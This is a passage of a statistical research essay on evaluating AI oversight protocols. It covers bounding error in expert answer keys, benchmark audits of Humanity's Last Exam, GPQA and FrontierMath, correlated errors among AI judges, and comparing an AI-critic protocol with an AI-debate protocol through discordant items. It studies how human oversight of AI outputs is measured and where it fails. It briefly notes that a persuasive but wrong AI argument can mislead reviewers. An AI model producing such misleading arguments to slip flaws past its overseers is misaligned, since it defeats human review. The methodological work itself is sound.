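*VeRA* (2026) produces new versions of competition maths questions, with programs that compute the answers. Experts checked 220 questions with their answers and found no errors. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but there could still be some. Eleven of the 220 only restated existing questions, leaving 209 new ones. If 1.4% of answers were wrong, a random sample of 209 would still contain no errors one time in twenty, so 1.4% is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. Versions of the same question share a program, so one mistake could make several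 answers wrong. Counting each family of versions once leaves 149 independent checks and raises the limit to 2.0%.

**Later outcomes.** The web shop could also wait to see what happens after a patch goes live. If the patch causes customers to be charged twice, it was flawed, even though the engineer approved it. But waiting takes months and exposes customers to the bugs. Even then, a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody has yet paid at the wrong instant, and patches that the engineer rejected never go live. Medical statisticians call this kind of gap verification bias. Outcomes can prove that the engineer approved some flawed patches, but they rarely show how many, and they provide almost no evidence about false alarms.

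### Easy items and hard items

All of these checks work best on items whose answers are easy to settle, which are probably the items that experts get right. Suppose the experimenters check 50 of the 200 patches in the original example and find that the engineer mislabelled 2. If the 50 are a random sample, the estimated error rate is 4%, and the experimenters can be 95% confident that it is below about 12%. If they are the 50 easiest to check, the other 150 labels could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 76%. Choi and colleagues give the same kind of bound for partly audited AI answers.

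Experimenters can deal with this by sampling easy and hard items separately and weighting each group by its size. Choi and colleagues grouped AI answers by the confidence the models had expressed. Their estimates of overall accuracy were valid even though that confidence was often misplaced, because the method needs only random sampling within each group. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, compared with 4.6 when they took equal numbers from each. Experimenters could use the same design here if engineers rated their confidence in each label.

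The auditors will still be unable to resolve some sampled items, and dropping these would bring back the bias towards easy items. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), a multiple-choice test, instead includes them in its reported range. Its audit found more than one valid answer for questions making up 6.3% of the weighted sample, and a further 8.0% remained unresolved. The range is therefore 6.3% to 14.3%, where the upper end is the rate if every unresolved question has the same fault.

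### What audits of expert keys have found

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the leading AI models of the time. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts also took part. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation. The exam's makers later checked a set of health-related questions themselves and found an 18% disagreement rate, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

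According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos also blames the selection rule, which favoured questions that AI models got wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key. If AI models solve 80% of the other 950, the rule removes those and leaves 190. It also keeps almost all of the 50 with wrong keys, because the models almost never give the same wrong answer as the key. The final exam then has about 240 questions, and about 21% have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions. An oversight experiment that keeps only items on which an AI disagreed with the expert would concentrate expert errors in the same way.

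Physics questions from the exam had similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of them and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. It also dropped others that had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of cycles, for which one million and ten million are equally standard choices.

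The largest audit covered the whole exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists judge each question, answer and written solution separately. AI models also attempted every question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle 689. Some repairs changed only the written solution, so the answer key's error rate is lower than the 73% of items that didn't pass. About half of the answers to those 1,832 items were valid, which leaves roughly 900 answers, more than a third of the exam, wrong or undecidable. On the repaired version, AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average.

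GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, had more careful checks from the start. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in each question's field chose the author's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The key to a Diamond question can therefore be wrong only if both experts made the same mistake as the author.

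A few errors seem to have survived. The validators for *FindTheFlaws* marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because they disagreed with the authors. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that about 8% may be invalid, according to labindex, a website that tracks AI benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. If 8% of the keyed answers were wrong, the model must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 4.3% of the questions, because it disagrees with the key on only 3.7%. It might have learned those answers in training. But an invalid question can still have a defensible keyed answer, so the 8% may overstate the share of wrong answers.

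Searching for suspicious questions takes less work than checking a random sample, but it can't set an upper limit on the error rate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flagged questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers across many models didn't fit the rest of the test, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. Stanford AI Lab reports that such methods find many errors quickly and then level off, so many may remain undetected.

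An unusual pattern of model answers doesn't always mean the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models seemed to guess at random, while stronger ones agreed on a different answer from the key. The key might be wrong, or the stronger models might have chosen a wrong answer designed to look right, and non-experts couldn't tell which.

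*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked multiple-choice questions only if at most one model had matched the key. It found two wrong answers in the key, both for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This check would miss any wrong answer in the key that two or more models also gave.

FrontierMath shows that a reasonable-looking limit on expert error can be far too low. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to this set of very hard maths problems, which experts vetted. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimated error rate as 7% to 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. Epoch AI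 corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

Some of those errors may not have made the keyed answer wrong. Still, for an overseer with an apparent accuracy of 85%, raising the error limit from 10% to 42% would widen the range for true accuracy from 75%–95% to 43%–100%.

### How often judges err together

A limit on shared errors also needs evidence, and the best measurements come from AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 language-reasoning items, scoring them against the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

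Researchers often summarise this with the correlation between judges' errors, φ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. A panel of k judges is then worth about

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. For the nine models, the average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. Human annotators' errors overlapped less. By the same measure, they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the study's three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

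Other panels give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt labelled shopping data and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 when the models came from the same family and 0.34 when they didn't. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

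Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the key. If the key is wrong and every judge is right, the scoring records a shared error. Subjective questions add to the problem. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five AI judges with people rating answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective measures, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% and 66% as strong as people's agreement with each other. On a measure with checkable requirements, it was 88% as strong. Correlations measured on subjective tasks may therefore be too high for checkable questions, such as whether a patch charges customers twice.

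The correlation matters because it determines how much expert error a given amount of disagreement implies. If two engineers each have an error rate e, then

disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ).

The engineers in the earlier example disagreed on 20% of patches. Assuming they are equally accurate and better than chance, their error rates would be:

| Correlation between the engineers' errors | Each engineer's error rate | Shared errors |
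|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.4 | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 27.6% | 17.6% |

The 3% limit on shared errors used earlier therefore requires a correlation of only about 0.1. That might hold for two engineers who work separately, but it would be hard to defend if both used the same AI assistant, since correlations between AI judges are usually higher.

None of these studies measured how often an AI-assisted overseer and an expert make the same mistakes, which is the most important figure for an oversight experiment. The results for AI judges suggest that this rate depends on how the expert works. An overseer who relies on an AI critic will probably repeat some of the critic's mistakes. An expert working unaided may catch them, but one who consults a model from the same family as the critic is less likely to. Experimenters could measure the overlap by planting flaws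 and counting how many the overseer and the expert both miss, with and without the critic.

### Using a prior instead of a limit

A firm error limit is a crude way to express what experimenters believe. A limit of 10% treats an error rate of 9.9% as possible and one of 10.1% as impossible. It also does not show that some values below the limit are more plausible than others. Bayesian statisticians instead start with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and update it with the data.

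The statistician Paul Gustafson has argued for using priors even when the data can't identify the answer, including in the book *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models* (2015). Researchers can put a sensible prior on how far the errors overlap instead of assuming independence. The answer is less precise but may be closer to the truth on average. This approach also gives them probabilities, which are often more useful than a range for choosing a protocol.

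The difficulty is that the prior continues to affect the answer however much data the experimenters collect. Take the earlier case where the engineer mislabelled 6% of patches and the reviewer's accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 91%, but with an unlimited number of patches. Three analysts have different priors for the fraction of the engineer's mistakes that the reviewer repeats, and all three treat every error rate for the reviewer on the remaining patches as equally likely:

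| Prior for the fraction of mistakes repeated | Average estimate of accuracy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction equally likely | 85.0% | 79.3% to 90.7% |
| Probably high, averaging 80% (a Beta(8, 2) distribution) | 81.4% | 79.3% to 84.8% |
| Probably low, averaging 20% (a Beta(2, 8) distribution) | 88.6% | 85.2% to 90.7% |

A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, according to the analyst's prior and the data. The last two intervals don't overlap, although both analysts have the same unlimited data. Even the apparently neutral prior in the top row affects the result, because it makes 85% the average estimate only because 85% is halfway between the bounds.

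Priors are more useful when data can update them. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) start by treating every possible error rate for an AI judge as equally likely. They update this prior using a small set of human labels, which they assume are correct, and then confine the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate to 75% credible intervals. These narrow limits reduced the typical error of their estimates, but they warn that limits which exclude the true rates bias the result. The chance that both rates fall inside their intervals is about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), so experimenters who want reliable bounds would need wider intervals.

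Experimenters can report both bounds and credible intervals. The bounds show what follows from the agreement table and the error limit alone, and the credible intervals show how much further each prior narrows them. If the new protocol looks better under one sensible prior and the old one looks better under another, a random audit of the expert's labels might settle the disagreement, particularly if it records how often the overseer repeated the expert's mistakes.

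## Comparing two protocols on the same items

Many oversight experiments test which of two protocols works better. This is easier than measuring how accurate either one is, because many of the expert's mistakes affect both scores equally and cancel when experimenters subtract one score from the other.

Suppose the web shop tries two protocols on the same 200 patches. Under protocol S, a reviewer reads the patch with an AI critic at hand. Under protocol T, another reviewer reads a debate about the patch between two AIs. The experimenters draw lots for each patch to decide which reviewer uses which protocol, so that a difference in skill between the reviewers doesn't favour S or T. An engineer then labels every patch:

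| Group | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both protocols match the engineer | 148 | 74% |
| Only S matches | 24 | 12% |
| Only T matches | 10 | 5% |
| Neither matches | 18 | 9% |

S agrees with the engineer on 86% of patches and T on 79%, so S appears to be 7 points ahead.

### Why only the discordant items count

The two protocols gave the same verdict on 166 of the patches. On each of these, they were either both right or both wrong, so these patches don't affect the difference in accuracy. The protocols gave different verdicts on the other 34 patches (17%), which are called discordant items. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one protocol is right on each discordant item.

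Let q1 be the share of patches on which only S matches the engineer, and q2 the share on which only T does. If the engineer is right about all the discordant patches, S leads by q1 − q2. Each mistake among them gives one protocol credit that belongs to the other, so correcting it shifts the lead by two patches. If the engineer mislabelled at most a share e of all patches, S's true lead is smallest when the mistakes fall where only S matched, and largest when they fall where only T matched:

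**q1 − q2 − 2·min(e, q1) ≤ accuracy of S − accuracy of T ≤ q1 − q2 + 2·min(e, q2).**

The bounds include minimums because the engineer can't mislabel more patches in a group than the group contains. The bounds are sharp because any number of labels in either group could be wrong.

Experimenters could instead use the A ± e rule to find a range for each protocol and subtract one range from the other. Here are both methods, in percentage points:

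| Expert error limit | S's lead, from separate ranges | S's lead, bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to +100 | −17 to +17 |
| 10% | −13 to +27 | −13 to +17 |
| 5% | −3 to +17 | −3 to +17 |
| 3% | +1 to +13 | +1 to +13 |

With a small limit, the two methods agree, because one mistake on a patch where only S matched makes S look better and T look worse. With a larger limit, the separate ranges allow combinations that can't occur. The lead can't exceed the share of discordant items, which is 17% here.

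Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, traces the extra width to items with unknown true labels, because subtracting separate ranges lets such an item count as flawed when scoring one candidate and as sound when scoring the other. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, found the same problem when comparing human decisions with an algorithm's. For example, a hospital may learn whether a patient is ill only if a doctor orders a test. Patients whom neither the doctor nor the algorithm would test can't affect which of the two is more accurate. If they make up 30% of patients and the hospital knows nothing about their health, subtracting separate ranges makes the result at least 60 percentage points wider than necessary.

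### How much expert error a lead can survive

The lower bound is above zero only if e is less than half the apparent gap. For a 7-point gap, e must be below 3.5%, or 7 of the 200 patches. S must be better if there are fewer than 7 mistakes, but the protocols could be tied if there are 7.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) derive the same factor of two for AI judges. If a judge's scores match the true scores on a share r of items, the judge is sure to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Because the best models often differ by only a few points, Dorner et al. conclude that a judge would need to match the true scores on more than 99% of items.

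That requirement is stricter than necessary when both protocols judge the same items, because only mistakes on discordant items affect the comparison. If the engineer is wrong on at most 10% of the 34 discordant patches, those mistakes affect at most 1.7% of the batch, and S's lead is between 3.6 and 10.4 points. S's lead would be in doubt only if the engineer were wrong on more than about a fifth of the discordant patches.

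However, a limit on the engineer's error rate for the whole batch doesn't justify that 10% figure. A 5% limit allows 10 mistakes, and if all 10 were among the discordant patches, the engineer would be wrong on 29% of them. The engineer may well be wrong more often on these patches, which are probably harder than average because two reviewers reached opposite verdicts on them.

The same lead is also safer when the protocols rarely disagree:

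| Only S matches | Only T matches | Apparent lead | Error rate on discordant items that could erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0% | 7 points | 50% |
| 12% | 5% | 7 points | 21% |
| 27% | 20% | 7 points | 7% |

Experimenters should therefore publish q1 and q2 as well as the two agreement rates. Readers can't work them out from the agreement rates alone.

### Relabelling only the discordant items

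To settle which protocol is better, the experimenters can ask a panel of better-qualified engineers to judge the 34 discordant patches. Suppose the panel overturns 6 of the engineer's labels, 4 on patches where only S matched the engineer and 2 where only T did. S was then right on 20 + 2 = 22 of the patches and T on 8 + 4 = 12, so S leads by 10 patches, or 5 points. If the panel made no mistakes, that lead is exact for this batch, even though neither protocol's accuracy is known. If the panel may be wrong on up to 2 of the 34, the lead is between 3 and 7 points.

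Relabelling all 200 patches would take about six times as many verdicts as relabelling the 34 discordant ones and would not make the comparison any more precise. Experimenters who care only about the comparison can also skip the first round of labels, run both protocols, and send only the discordant patches to experts. Five engineers could each judge all 34 with a total of 170 verdicts, fewer than the 200 one engineer would give to label the whole batch.

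The saving depends on how often the protocols disagree. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,200 pairs of automatic classifiers on batches of 500 items. The pairs disagreed on about 55 items per batch on average, or about 31 when the researchers used only one pair from each batch, chosen by its performance on other data. Human reviewers may well disagree more often than two classifiers trained on the same data.

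Unlike discrepant resolution, this procedure favours neither side, because the experimenters choose patches on which S and T disagree, and each new ruling can help either one. The panel shouldn't know which protocol gave which verdict. It also shouldn't read the critic's comments or the debate, because a persuasive but wrong argument could mislead the panel just as it misled the reviewer. If the panel decides both verdicts on a patch are reasonable, both protocols were right and the patch drops out of the comparison.

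### The case for more labels instead of better ones

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue against labeling items more than once when using a fixed budget of fallible labels to find the better of two classifiers. They prove that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items picks the better classifier more often than a majority vote of several labels on each of fewer items.

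Suppose each label is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of which classifier is right. The apparent gap between the classifiers is then, on average, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 times the true gap, so it has the right sign but is too small. A majority vote of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.79, an improvement of about a third. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items helps more, because it reduces sampling error by a factor of 1.73.

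The theorem doesn't cover the panel. It assumes that the extra labels come from the same pool of labellers, whereas the panel is better qualified than the engineer. It also assumes that experimenters choose what to label without looking at where the classifiers disagree. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for cases where unlabelled items are hard to obtain. In an oversight experiment they often are, because each new patch takes two reviewers' time.

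Another exception matters more. One label per item can fail if the labels' errors favour the worse classifier. Suppose S alone is right on 10% of patches and T alone on 6%, so S is truly 4 points better. S's advantage comes mainly from subtle bugs, and the engineer labels only 60% of S's patches correctly, compared with 95% of T's. The apparent lead is

(2 × 0.60 − 1) × 10 − (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 6 = 2.0 − 5.4 = −3.4 points.

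S now appears to be worse, and more labels from the same engineer would only make the experimenters more confident in the wrong answer. S would appear better only if the engineer were right on more than 77% of the patches that S alone got right. A protocol that catches what experts miss will tend to produce such wrong rankings. Dorner and Hardt call them unusual, which may be true for ordinary classifiers.

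### A reversed ranking

The toxicity data in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* contain a real example. Measured against the experts' rulings on 1,000 texts, GPT-4 was right on 82.2% and GPT-4 Turbo on 72.7%, a difference of 9.5 points. Suppose an experimenter didn't have those rulings and used Claude-2's verdicts as the answer key instead:

| Group | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo give the same verdict | 82.5% |
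| Only GPT-4 matches Claude-2 | 7.3% |
| Only GPT-4 Turbo matches Claude-2 | 10.2% |

GPT-4 agrees with Claude-2 on 60.6% of the texts and GPT-4 Turbo on 63.5%. The better model therefore appears to be 2.9 points worse.

The reversal happened because Claude-2 flagged only 27% of the texts, although 65% were toxic. GPT-4 caught 87 more toxic texts than GPT-4 Turbo, but many of the texts that GPT-4 flagged and GPT-4 Turbo did not were also unflagged by Claude-2. When Claude-2's labels were used as the answer key, GPT-4's correct flags on those texts counted as errors.

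Claude-2 was wrong on 47.4% of the texts, so any valid error limit is far above both 7.3% and 10.2%. The bounds on GPT-4's lead over GPT-4 Turbo are then −17.5 to +17.5 points, which contain the true value of 9.5 but don't show which model is better. Expert rulings on the 175 texts where the two models disagreed would have settled which is better, since GPT-4 was right on 135 of them and GPT-4 Turbo on 40.

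A good answer key can reverse a ranking of models, as can one that is wrong almost half the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with two possible verdicts, the ranking always reverses if every model is right wherever the key is right. Each model then disagrees with the key only where the key is wrong and the model is right, so the most accurate model disagrees most and ranks last.

Suppose the engineer is right on 180 of 200 patches, and both protocols are right on those 180. On the other 20, S is right on 16, and T is right on only 6, all of them among S's 16. S's true accuracy is 98% and T's is 93%, but S agrees with the engineer on only 92% of patches, while T agrees on 97%. If the engineer's error rate is correctly limited to 10%, the bounds on S's lead are −5 to +5 points. S's true lead is 5 points, at the top of that range.

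Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They created fictitious better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. When they ranked all of these by agreement with GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions, the ranking was badly distorted. The distortion was milder, though still strong, when they used Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank ten real models that led the test in mid-2024.

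### Scores other than accuracy

Discordant items also settle the comparison for any score that assigns a fixed cost to each type of error. Suppose the panel finds that 14 of the 34 discordant patches are flawed and 20 are sound:

| | S is right | T is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed patches | 11 | 3 |
| Sound patches | 11 | 9 |

T therefore made 8 more false approvals and 2 more false alarms than S. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false alarm, T's extra errors over the batch are as bad as 82 false alarms.

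The panel's rulings also show that S has higher sensitivity and specificity, but not by how much. S caught 8 more flawed patches than T, which is a 20-point difference in sensitivity if the batch contains 40 flawed patches, but a 10-point difference if it contains 80. To find out, the experimenters would need to know how many of the patches on which the protocols agreed are flawed.

For some scores, such as F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, even the ranking can depend on those other patches. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give a ten-item example, restated here in terms of patches. S and T both flag three patches and both pass four. S flags the remaining three, only one of which is flawed, and T passes them. Three of the seven patches on which they agree are also flawed. If those are the three that both flagged, F1 is 0.80 for S and 0.86 for T. If they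 are among the four that both passed, F1 is 0.20 for S and 0 for T. The labels on the patches where S and T disagree and the total number of flaws are the same in both cases, but T scores higher in the first and S in the second.

When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues wanted only a choice within 0.01 of the better F1 score, they needed about 75 labels per batch of 500 on average, including those on the disagreements. In the comparisons they had held back for testing, labels on the disagreements alone were enough to guarantee such a choice 79% of the time when they bounded the difference directly, compared with 7% when they subtracted separate ranges. Their guarantees assume that all the labels are correct.

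Scores that account for confidence need even more labels. Kuboyama studied one that penalises errors more heavily when the classifier was more confident. Across 108 comparisons, labelling the disagreements was enough to settle every choice based on accuracy but none based on this score. Even with hindsight, the smallest set of labels that would have settled a choice based on this score covered 56% to 57% of the items on average. This matters for protocols in which overseers decide the cases they are sure of and pass the rest to someone else.

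### More than two answers

With three possible verdicts instead of two, S and T may disagree and both be wrong. S, T and the engineer may also give three different answers on some patches. Let q3 be the share of patches where this happens.

Correcting the engineer on a patch where only S matched still lowers S's lead by two patches if T was right, but by only one if T was wrong too. Correcting the engineer on a patch in the q3 group changes the lead by at most one. In the worst case, the mistakes therefore fall first on patches where only S matched, and any left over fall in the q3 group. The lower bound becomes

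q1 − q2 − 2·min(e, q1) − min(q3, max(e − q1, 0)),

and the upper bound is

q1 − q2 + 2·min(e, q2) + min(q3, max(e − q2, 0)).

With q1 = 12%, q2 = 5% and q3 = 4%, a 5% error limit gives −3 to +17 points, the same as with two answers. A 10% limit gives −13 to +21, instead of −13 to +17. The half-gap condition doesn't change, because half the gap is always less than q1. The panel also has to judge the q3 patches, which raises its work from 17% to 21% of the batch.

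### Different items for each protocol

Experimenters sometimes run each protocol on a separate batch of patches, because a reviewer who has already seen a patch can't judge it afresh under a second protocol, and there may not be enough reviewers to give every patch to two people. If they assign patches to the batches at random, they can still compare the protocols, but each patch gets only one verdict, so there are no discordant items.

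Suppose S matches the engineer on 86% of one batch of 200 items and T on 79% of another. The engineer may have been too generous to S in one batch and too harsh on T in the other, or the reverse, so S's lead is 7 points give or take 2e, as long as neither accuracy goes below 0 or above 100%. If the engineer's error rate e is at most 5%, the lead is between −3 and +17 points, the same range as before. At a 10% limit, the range is −13 to +27, because the discordance rate no longer caps the lead when the batches are separate. With no limit, the lead could be anything from −100 to +100.

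More importantly, the experimenters can no longer determine the exact lead with 34 rulings. They would have to relabel all 400 patches. Relabelling a random sample would take less work but would add sampling error.

### Choosing a protocol when the range includes zero

A range of −3 to +17 means that S is at most 3 points worse than T and could be as much as 17 points better. Experimenters can't publish this as proof that S is better, but it is enough for a manager who has to use one of the two protocols next month to make a sensible choice.

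Manski recommends the minimax regret rule. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available option, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Choosing S could turn out at most 3 points worse than choosing T, while choosing T could turn out as much as 17 points worse than choosing S, so under this rule the manager chooses S.

The rule picks S if the middle of the range is above zero. With an error limit of 5% or less, the middle is the apparent gap. Above 5%, the middle moves towards zero as the limit rises, and reaches it at 12%, when the range is −17 to +17 and the rule picks neither protocol.

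The calculation can include costs. If the AI critic's cost equals the value of 4 points of accuracy to the shop, the range for S's net advantage is −7 to +13, and the rule still picks S. If the cost equals the value of 8 points, the range is −11 to +9, and the rule picks T. The regret also limits the value of more evidence. Before costs, a manager who would otherwise use S can gain at most 3 points of accuracy by having the panel judge the discordant patches.

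Maximin, another cautious rule, picks the option with the best worst case. With a 5% error limit, S is at least 81% accurate and T at least 74%, so maximin also picks S. But there is a good reason to prefer minimax regret: in a large class of such problems, a decision maker can follow maximin perfectly while ignoring all the data, as Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*.

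If the manager can use both protocols, the minimax-regret rule recommends splitting the work. For a range from L (below zero) to U (above zero), *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) gives the share for S as

U ÷ (U − L) = 17 ÷ (17 + 3) = 85%.

With this split, if S is 17 points better, the shop loses 0.15 × 17 = 2.55 points by sending 15% of patches to T. If T is 3 points better, it loses 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 points by sending 85% to S. The split reduces the worst-case regret from 3 points to 2.55. According to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), the rule gives all the work to one option only if that option is better under every possibility the data allow.

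A gain of less than half a point may not justify running two systems. Using two can also raise ethical or legal objections, because laws or norms of equal treatment often require a planner to treat everyone alike (*Econometrics For Decision Making*, 2019). This hardly matters for patches, but it would if the overseer were checking an AI's decisions on benefit claims.

In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) add sampling error to the problem. They compare k, the furthest the true effect can be from the one the data measure, with the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Here k is 2e. If k is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the manager should use the protocol that appears better, even if the range around the estimate includes zero. For the 200 patches, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points, so this rule applies when the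 error limit is below about 1.8%.

With a larger k, the rule sometimes chooses at random. At a 5% error limit and an apparent lead of 7 points, it picks S with 85% probability, the same as for the split. If the apparent lead were more than about 10 points, it would always pick S. Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that choosing at random may be controversial, and a manager might find it hard to explain to customers why the protocol that checked the payment system was chosen that way.

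None of these rules can make up for an error limit that is too low. Suppose an experimenter used Claude-2 as the answer key for the toxic texts and assumed it was wrong on at most 5% of them. The range for GPT-4's lead over GPT-4 Turbo would then be −12.9 to +7.1 points. This range excludes the true lead of 9.5 points, and minimax regret would pick GPT-4 Turbo.

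## Computing the bounds and adding sampling error

Each formula so far fits one table and one kind of assumption. There may be no formula for a second protocol or for several assumptions at once. Experimenters can then use linear programming, which works whenever the quantity of interest and every constraint are sums of unknowns with fixed weights. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* sets up such a program for panels of AI judges, and the same steps work for two protocols and an expert.

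### Splitting each cell by the truth

Take the 200 patches from the comparison of protocol S (a reviewer with an AI critic) and protocol T (a reviewer reading a debate). Three judges with two possible verdicts can produce eight combinations. Each of those eight cells contains an unknown number of flawed patches, f, and an unknown number of sound ones, s, which makes 16 unknowns. The counts below are invented but match the earlier totals:

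| Cell | S | T | Engineer | Patches | Truly flawed | Truly sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flags | flags | flags | 30 | f1 | s1 |
| 2 | flags | passes | flags | 10 | f2 | s2 |
| 3 | passes | flags | flags | 4 | f3 | s3 |
| 4 | passes | passes | flags | 6 | f4 | s4 |
| 5 | flags | flags | passes | 12 | f5 | s5 |
| 6 | flags | passes | passes | 6 | f6 | s6 |
| 7 | passes | flags | passes | 14 | f7 | s7 |
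| 8 | passes | passes | passes | 118 | f8 | s8 |

No unknown can be negative, and the two parts of each cell must add up to its count: f1 + s1 = 30, f2 + s2 = 10, and so on. The protocols' verdicts differ only in cells 2, 3, 6 and 7, so S's lead, in patches, is

(f2 − s2) + (f6 − s6) + (s3 − f3) + (s7 − f7).

Each assumption then becomes one more line:

- The engineer mislabelled at most 10 patches: s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 + f5 + f6 + f7 + f8 ≤ 10.
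- The engineer catches at least 90% of flaws: f1 + f2 + f3 + f4 ≥ 0.9 × (f1 + … + f8).
- The engineer passes at least 98% of sound patches: s5 + s6 + s7 + s8 ≥ 0.98 × (s1 + … + s8).
- Both reviewers also miss at least half of the flaws that the engineer misses: f8 ≥ 0.5 × (f5 + f6 + f7 + f8).

A standard solver minimises S's lead under the chosen lines and then maximises it. Dividing by 200 gives these bounds:

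| Assumptions | S's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17 to +17 |
| At most 10 mislabelled patches | −3 to +17 |
| Engineer at least 90% sensitive and 98% specific | −1.2 to +15.2 |
| Same, and both reviewers miss at least half of the flaws the engineer misses | +1.4 to +12.6 |

The first two rows match the closed-form bounds on the difference. In the last row, S is ahead, but only under an assumption about three judges' shared errors. The experimenters would have to support that assumption with evidence such as planted flaws.

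These bounds are sharp. Every solution specifies the flawed share of every cell, reproduces the table, and satisfies every assumption. The smallest and largest leads the solver finds each come from a solution. Mixing two solutions in any proportion gives another solution, so every lead in between is also possible.

Sharp bounds require putting the whole table and all the assumptions into one program, because bounding the answer under each assumption separately and keeping the overlap can give a wider range. For the toxic texts in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, however, the full program and the overlap of the three judges' separate ranges agreed to four decimal places.

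Sensitivity needs an extra step because it is a ratio of two unknowns. For a candidate value v, the experimenters add the equation f1 + f2 + f5 + f6 = v × (f1 + … + f8) and check whether any solution exists. They repeat this for many values of v, and the values that have a solution give the range for S's sensitivity.

### When no solution exists

Sometimes the program is infeasible, meaning that no set of true answers fits both the table and the assumptions. At least one assumption must then be wrong, but the solver's result doesn't show which. Corrada-Emmanuel's no-knowledge alarms go off in this situation. One would go off, for instance, if a manager required 95% accuracy from both S and T, which disagree on 17% of these patches. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, three AI models graded a fourth model's arithmetic, and Mistral-Large and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed so much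 that no answer key could have let both meet the required standard.

Infeasibility proves the assumption false if the assumption is about this particular batch, but might only reflect sampling error if the assumption is about long-run accuracy. Budanova and Mbakop (2026) point out in *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* that the probability of a false contradiction doesn't always go to zero as the sample grows. Suppose that in the long run the engineer wrongly flags exactly 5% of sound patches, and an AI agent never writes a flawed one. The engineer will flag slightly fewer than 5% in about half of all large batches, and no flaw rate fits those batches.

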